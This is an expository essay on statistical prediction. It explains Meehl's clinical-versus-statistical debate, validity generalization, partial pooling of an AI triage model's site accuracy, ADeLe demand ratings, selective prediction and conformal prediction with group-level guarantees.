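In 1954, Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up the case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines recorded facts. Imrey and Dawid, summarising the half-century of research that followed, report that statistical predictions usually matched or outperformed those of experts in many areas of health and behaviour. This is relevant to someone who finds 35% too crude and may prefer the opinion of a psychiatrist who has met the offender. The evidence on violence scales is less clear, since a 2012 review found mixed results and did not screen the studies for quality.

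The experts may have done poorly partly because people readily build a story around the facts of a case and trust it too much. Memorable cases also make experts look better than they are. Colleagues hear about it when a psychiatrist overrules a scale and turns out to be right, but nobody can identify the person who would have been assaulted if staff hadn't followed the scale.

A nurse who has watched the clinic's AI triage model handle a dozen messages may feel sure that it does badly with elderly patients. If the nurse kept no count, the model's overall accuracy at the clinic is probably the better guide until someone checks its accuracy with elderly patients.

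Meehl allowed an exception for decisive facts, which psychologists call the broken-leg case. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Imrey and Dawid similarly doubt that many people would want a court to disregard an offender's physical incapacity because a scale doesn't include it.

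A broken leg justifies overruling the group figure because its effect is nearly certain and the formula doesn't account for it. Similarly, the triage model's 90% accuracy on written messages doesn't apply to a patient who describes their symptoms only in an attached photo, which the model can't open. The impression that a patient is complicated is a much weaker reason to overrule the figure, because the 90% already includes complicated patients. A nurse who treats every third message as an exception has gone back to clinical prediction.

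### When differences between sites are mostly noise

The clinic's 70% may not be decisive, even though it comes from the place where the model will be used. Employers once gave local results the same weight when judging hiring tests. Personnel psychologists measure a test's validity by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. This correlation varied so much between studies, even for the same test and similar jobs, that for more than fifty years most of them believed it depended on the workplace. They therefore advised each employer to run its own study.

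Schmidt and Hunter (1977) proposed that the variation might be an artefact, meaning that it came from how researchers did the studies rather than from the workplaces. The main suspect was sampling error. If a test's true correlation with performance is ρ and a study includes N employees, chance alone gives the observed correlation a variance of about

(1 − ρ²)² / (N − 1)

With a correlation of 0.20, which is typical before corrections, and 70 employees per study, the standard deviation from sampling error is 0.12. Even if the test worked equally well everywhere, 95% of studies would report a correlation between −0.03 and 0.43, so one employer would conclude that the test was useless and another that it was excellent.

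Later research largely supported the proposal. In *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993) analysed a large database and found that artefacts explained an average of 82% of the variation in validity, up from 70% with less accurate methods. They also describe two more direct tests, in which the results of small studies from the same workplace varied about as much as those of studies from different workplaces. If the workplace determined validity, studies from the same workplace should have agreed.

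Schmidt and colleagues suspect that there is no real variation between workplaces. They point to six further artefacts that they could not correct for, and to three projects in which a single team ran every study carefully and artefacts explained all the variation on average. This claim is harder to establish than the practical one, now widely accepted by psychologists, that a test that predicts performance for a job in most workplaces will be of some use for that job in a new one.

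AI models may vary more between sites than hiring tests do, but the warning about small samples still applies. In METR's study of AI-written code, for example, the gap between automated tests and maintainers' judgments was five points wider for one project than for another. With so few patches per project, chance could easily produce that difference.

Pooling many studies reduces chance errors but leaves any error that the studies share. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, found such an error in the same literature. Employers can observe job performance only for the people they hire. If they hire the top scorers on a test, the scores of those hired cover a narrower range. This lowers the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. If a firm hires the top-scoring half of applicants,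 the standard deviation of scores falls to 0.60 of its original value, and the standard correction raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.46.

But many studies tested existing employees whom the firm had chosen another way, such as by interview. Their scores usually keep at least 0.90 of the original spread, so the corrected figure should be no higher than about 0.33. Researchers had often applied the large correction to both kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues lowered the average validity estimates for many hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews ranked highest. They conclude that the methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

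The revision lowers the average, but it is not by itself a reason to return to the belief that every workplace is different. Similarly, the clinic's risk is that all the other clinics might have marked the model against the same faulty answer key. If so, the 90% would be wrong everywhere, and results from more clinics would only make it look more certain.

### Combining local results with the wider record

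The manager can use an estimate between 70% and 90%. Schmidt and Hunter's 1977 method was Bayesian, which means it starts from what earlier studies found and adjusts for new data. When earlier results are too inconsistent to settle the matter alone, the method combines them with a local study. Statisticians call this compromise partial pooling.

The simplest version treats the record from other sites as a number of extra cases. If the record is worth 50 cases, of which the model got 45 right, the estimate for the clinic is

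(14 + 45) / (20 + 50) = 59/70 = 84%

The clinic's own results get 20/70 of the weight, or 29%, and the record gets the rest.

The record may contain thousands of patients and still be worth only 50 cases. Its worth depends on how much the sites differ. If m is the average accuracy across sites and s is the standard deviation of their true accuracies, then

worth of the record = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

With m at 90%, a record is worth 50 cases when s is 4.2 percentage points. Other values of s lead to different estimates from the same 14 out of 20:

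| Standard deviation between sites | Worth of the record | Estimate for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 224 cases | 88% |
| 4.2 points | 50 cases | 84% |
| 10 points | 8 cases | 76% |

If the model works almost equally well everywhere, a poor result from 20 patients is probably bad luck. If it works well at some sites and badly at others, the local result deserves more weight. To estimate s, which measures how much true performance varies between sites, the vendor needs results from a good number of sites and has to subtract the variation that sampling error alone would cause. With only three or four sites, the estimate is very unreliable.

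The group figure can be a better guide to a clinic's accuracy than the clinic's own results. Imagine many clinics whose true accuracies average 90%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and suppose each tests 20 patients. A clinic that estimates its accuracy from its own results alone will typically be off by 6.6 points. If it ignores those results and assumes 90%, it will typically be off by 4.2 points, and if it combines the two, by 3.6. Its own results become a better guide than the group figure only once it has tested more than 50 patients.

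These figures are averages over clinics, and they apply only if the new clinic resembles those in the record. If it doesn't, partial pooling moves its estimate away from the true value. Suppose the model's true accuracy at this clinic is 70%, perhaps because many of its patients write in a language that patients elsewhere don't use. The combined estimate of 84% is then 14 points too high, while the estimate from the 20 local cases alone is correct. If the model continued to get 70% right, the clinic would have to test it on 450 patients before the combined estimate fell to 72%.

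The local result can give some warning that the clinic differs from those in the record. Only about 3% of clinics like those in the record would see the model get 14 or fewer right out of 20. That is unusual enough for the manager to look for an explanation. It doesn't prove that the clinic is different, since a vendor with 100 such customers should expect about three results this bad.

A known difference that plausibly affects the model should settle the matter, much as a broken leg does for one person. If half of this clinic's patients write in Swahili and all the patients in the record write in English, the manager should look for results from clinics with a similar mix of languages. If there are none, the clinic has only its own result of 14 correct out of 20, which is compatible with an accuracy from about 48% to 85%, and it needs to test the model on more patients before relying on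 it.

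## Predictions and guarantees for individual cases

An estimate of 84% gives the clinic's manager the same figure for every patient, although some messages are much easier to triage than others. The manager would like to know in advance which messages the model will get wrong. A forecast for one message must still be based on the model's record on similar messages, so the reference class problem remains. But a forecaster can define "similar" by a fixed rule and then check whether the forecasts come true.

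### Rating what each item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates the demands each test item places on anyone who attempts it. It uses 18 scales that run from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is (atypicality) and how long a competent person would need for it (volume). A nineteenth figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

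A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The method has four steps:

1. A language model rates every item on every scale, following written rubrics with three sample items per level.
2. The evaluator runs the model under test on the rated items and works out, for each scale, what share it passes at each level. An item counts towards a level only if none of its other ratings is higher.
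3. The evaluator fits a falling logistic curve to these shares. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it passes half the items.
4. A separate predictor learns from the model's passes and failures how likely it is to pass an item with any given set of ratings.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on. The researchers then tested 15 models, and OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate.

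Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. A simple forecast puts the demand into the Rasch formula in place of the difficulty:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.3 − demand)))

This gives 79% for an item with a demand of 3 and 33% for one with a demand of 5. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) test a predictor that does this for all 18 scales and averages the results, giving more weight to low ones. The main results use a random forest, which combines the forecasts of many decision trees.

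These abilities depend much less on the mix of items than an average score does. Llama passed 62% of the items used for its natural science curve. If the evaluator added 500 copies of the hardest items, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The abilities also don't depend on how other models did, whereas item response theory normally estimates an item's difficulty from the answers of many models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, built a neural-network version of that theory from the results of 12 models on 41,871 items. It predicted single results with 80% accuracy, but it needs retraining before it can handle a new item, and every patient's message is a new item that no other model has answered.

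### How well the forecasts work

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues measured their forecasts by AUROC, the chance that an item the model passed had a higher forecast than an item it failed. They tested the predictor on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks it had not seen, and on entirely new benchmarks.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
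| The item's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The item's text, as an average of word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose a model fails 30% of items and a user keeps only the half with the highest forecasts. If the forecasts for passed and failed items each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the failure rate among the kept items is about 9% at an AUROC of 0.84, 15% at 0.75, and 30% at 0.50.

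The forecasts from all 19 ratings were also well calibrated. The average gap between the forecast and the observed pass rate was 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

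Even 0.84 is probably too optimistic for someone whose work is all of one kind. The items came from 63 tasks, and a predictor can score well by recognising which tasks are hard, without distinguishing between items from the same task. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested predictors mainly within one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Most of these predictors, which also used text embeddings, did little better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

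Reasoning models were harder to predict on unfamiliar material. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, since o1 passed 84% of all items. Current models would presumably pass even more, so the method needs harder items to stay useful. They add in the supplement that some failures will remain unpredictable, because models make lucky guesses, vary between runs, and sometimes answer differently when a question is reworded in a way that doesn't change its ratings.

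### Declining the doubtful cases

A forecast is useful if someone can act on it, for example by sending doubtful cases to a nurse. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of deferring doubtful cases, now known as selective prediction, to work by Chow in 1970. Describing a system that can decline to answer requires both the share of cases it answers and the error rate among those answers.

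A less accurate model can be the better choice if its failures are predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving systems. One often misses pedestrians at night but never by day, so the driver knows when to take over. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but they come at random. PredictaBoard therefore scores each model together with a predictor of its errors. The score is the share of items the pair can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

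The researchers paired each of 41 models with 12 predictors. With an error limit of 20%, the best pairs could accept a good share of the items. That share dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero at limits below 5%. It was also lower when the researchers used the same predictors on a different benchmark. These are early baselines, but at the time they were of little use to a hospital that could tolerate only one error in a hundred.

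Another source of information is the model's activations, the numbers inside its network as it processes a question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on activations recorded before the model had written anything. The predictors had an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings. The researchers matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost by sending each mathematics question to a model likely to solve it.

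They also estimated pass probabilities directly by running the smaller models 50 times on each question. The forecasts' rank correlation with these estimates was 0.64 for two mathematics models. The correlation was lower for GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran five times per question, and fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as they let the model reason for longer.

More reasoning also made it harder to predict whether the majority of GPT-OSS-20B's five answers would be right. Accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but a simple predictor's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible predictor reached 0.76, so much of the information was still there in a form the simple one could not use.

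### Asking the model

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed is easier, but the answers are usually too optimistic. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38.

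*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made when reviewing it afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

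An overconfident model can still be good at choosing which cases to decline. Suppose an agent completes 22 of 100 tasks, and that beforehand it gives a 95% chance of success for each of those 22 and 72% for each of the other 78. Its average forecast is 77%, far above its 22% success rate, but a user who accepts only forecasts above 90% will never see a failure. If it said 77% every time, its forecasts would not help the user tell successes from failures. The user has to find the right cut-off by checking past forecasts against results, and an agent left to decide for itself doesn't have this correction. Barkan and colleagues found that models made roughly rational decisions about which tasks to attempt given their own estimates, but the estimates were so high that the decisions were poor.

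*Safety-Flag* (2026) shows how much a confidence cut-off can help. It tested six models that label content as harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5-32B had an error rate of 4.4% on the half of the items where it was most confident, compared with 13.6% on a random half. Its error rate on the other half must have been about 23%, and people would have to review those items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same rule reduced the error rate only from 46% to 33%.

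A confidence signal that works on one kind of question may fail on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and compared this with a standard signal, the average probability the model gave to the words in its answer. With errors limited to 10%, self-checking raised the share of science questions that Qwen-7B could answer from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the gain was small, and another signal based on the total probability of the answer did better. The clinic would therefore have to test any cut-off on its own patients' messages.

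### Conformal prediction

None of these forecasts comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by giving a list of possible answers long enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose the triage model gives each of five urgency levels a probability, and the clinic wants its list to contain the right level 90% of the time. It has 99 past patients who played no part in training the model, and doctors have established the right level for each. The procedure is as follows:

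1. For each past patient, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right level. A high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every level whose score would be no higher than 0.85, which means every level with a probability of at least 15%.

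If the model gives a new patient 60% for "emergency", 25% for "urgent" and less than 15% for each of the other levels, the list is "emergency or urgent".

The method treats the new patient as one more draw from the same pool. If all 100 patients are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the right level. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model will produce long lists. However, new patients must resemble the old ones, so the guarantee can fail if the mix of patients changes in deployment.

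The guarantee is marginal, which means that the 90% is an average over all patients and over the different sets of 99 past patients the clinic could have used. With 99 past patients, the true rate at a particular clinic will usually be between about 83% and 95%.

An average of 90% leaves room for large differences. Suppose the list contains the right level for 95% of patients who write in English, who make up nine-tenths of the total, but for only 45% of those who write in Swahili:

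0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%

The clinic has met its guarantee, even though more than half of the people who write in Swahili get a list without the right answer. In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could still be wrong for every patient under 25.

Answers in ordinary language have no fixed options, so they need a different kind of list. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Quach and colleagues that samples several responses and rejects some. The method sets its sampling and rejection rules so that the remaining set contains at least one acceptable response with the required frequency, but the user still has to work out which response that is.

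Researchers have also adapted the method to systems that decline questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that conformal abstention limits the chance that the system releases a wrong answer, which differs from the error rate among the answers it releases. If a system answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong, it releases a wrong answer to 10% of all questions, but 50% of its released answers are wrong. Users see only the released answers, so they need the error rate among those.

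*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method for controlling that second figure. For each possible cut-off, the method calculates the error rate on the past questions that the system would have answered and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target. For example, 12 errors in 400 answers is 3%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is just under 5%, so this cut-off would meet a 5% target. The result is still an average over everyone who gets an answer.

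### Why no guarantee covers every individual

A patient would prefer a conditional guarantee, under which the prediction has a 90% chance of being right for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can provide this for every patient without assumptions about how the data behave. Barber and colleagues restate the result for numerical predictions, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure. Any method that provided the guarantee without such assumptions would have to give intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient.

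Data can't rule out surprises in kinds of cases that nobody has observed. Suppose the people whose records are almost identical to a given patient's make up one in a million of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 99.9% chance of including none of them.

Two worlds could be identical except for this tiny group. In the first, the group's blood pressure falls by about 10 points after treatment, as everyone else's does. In the second, it rises by 50. The two worlds almost always produce the same sample, so the method almost always gives the same interval in both. But the guarantee has to hold in the second world too, so the interval must include a rise of 50 about 90% of the time. The same argument works for any other value, so the interval will usually include any given value, however extreme, and is therefore of no use to the patient.

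With five urgency levels, by this argument, each level would have to be on the list about 90% of the time, however implausible it is. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that similar results hold for estimating the average outcome among people with exactly the same features. So a forecast such as "79% for this item" also can't have a useful margin of error for every possible item without assumptions.

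The result doesn't apply to records that many people share. If the clinic records only sex and age in decades, it can check its predictions for women in their forties, but the guarantee covers the group, not each woman in it. The result also doesn't rule out methods that make assumptions. If patients with similar records have similar outcomes, a method can learn about one patient from the others, and its predictions for individuals become accurate as the data grow. That assumption is often reasonable in medicine but less safe for language models, since a small change in wording led one model to give opposite advice about the same brain haemorrhage.

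### Guarantees for groups

One compromise is to extend the guarantee to every group above a certain size, whatever its members have in common. To guarantee 90% for every group with at least a tenth of the patients, the clinic could aim for 99% overall, because an overall error rate of 1% allows an error rate of at most 10% in a group of that size. Lists that are right 99% of the time may be too long to use, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude solution. This is because "every group" includes arbitrary ones, such as a collection of unrelated patients for whom the predictions happen to fail.

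More useful guarantees are possible if the clinic names the groups in advance. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, runs the conformal procedure separately in each group, so the threshold for new Swahili writers is calculated only from the scores of past ones. For a 90% guarantee, each group needs at least nine past patients. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and the list has to include every level. The groups also can't overlap, so the method can't treat a patient both as a Swahili writer and as someone over 70.

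Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) remove that restriction in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. Their method can build a threshold by adding an adjustment for each group a patient belongs to. For example, it might start from 0.85 and add 0.08 for writing in Swahili and 0.03 for being over 70, so a patient in both groups has a threshold of 0.96. It sets the adjustments so that the guarantee holds in every named group. An earlier method by Jung and colleagues used similar adjustments but could fall well short of the target, even with a lot of data.

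In the basic version of the method by Gibbs and colleagues, the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time in each group, and at most

90% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × group's share of patients)

where n is the number of past patients. The second term limits how far the method can overshoot, which it does by making lists longer than they need to be. With 999 past patients and ten groups, the limit is 5 percentage points for a group with a fifth of the patients. For a group with 2% of them it is 50 points, which is no limit at all. To get back to 5 points for that group, the clinic would need about 10,000 past patients, or 20,000 if it named twenty groups. A second version hits 90% exactly with any amount of data by making some of its choices at random, but a small group's lists may still be too long to help.

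Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, a related guarantee for forecasts, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires that events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time within every group in a large collection, such as Swahili writers or people over 70. They showed that this is achievable for any collection of large groups, and that the predictor can be only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups.

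A developer can achieve this by repeated correction. If the triage model is right for only 60% of the Swahili writers who have a forecast of 80%, the developer lowers those forecasts to 60% and looks for the next mismatch. Each correction reduces the average squared error of the forecasts. If this group makes up 5% of patients, the reduction is 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

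For these checks, the rarity of a group matters more than the number of groups. Measuring a pass rate near 90% to within 5 points takes about 138 cases from the group. If a developer makes 100 such checks, about five of the margins will miss the true rate by chance. Allowing for this roughly triples the number of cases needed per group, and for 1,000 checks the number is about four times the original 138. But to get enough cases from a group that makes up 0.2% of patients, the developer needs ten times as many patients overall as for a group that makes up 2%, regardless of the number of groups.

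*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) extends group guarantees to language models that can decline questions. Groups are especially hard to define for these models. A clinic has records of age and language, but a chatbot's developer may know little about a user beyond the text of the question. The developer could group questions by topic or by ADeLe's demand ratings, but broad topics may be too coarse. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied widely across prediction tasks on the same dataset.

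Whoever runs the system usually chooses the groups, and can define them only by attributes the system records. A law could require some groups, such as those defined by race or sex. Patients seldom help choose, and a patient whose group is not included has only the guarantees for the broader groups they belong to.

A 90% guarantee for each of two groups doesn't guarantee 90% for the people who are in both. Suppose a fifth of the over-70s write in Swahili, and their lists contain the right level only half the time, while the other over-70s' lists always contain it. The rate for the over-70s is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100% = 90%, as promised. The clinic can add "over 70 and writes in Swahili" as a group, and then a narrower group of those who also have chest pain. But if it has seen only three patients in that narrower group, calibrating separately for them would put all five urgency levels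 on the list.
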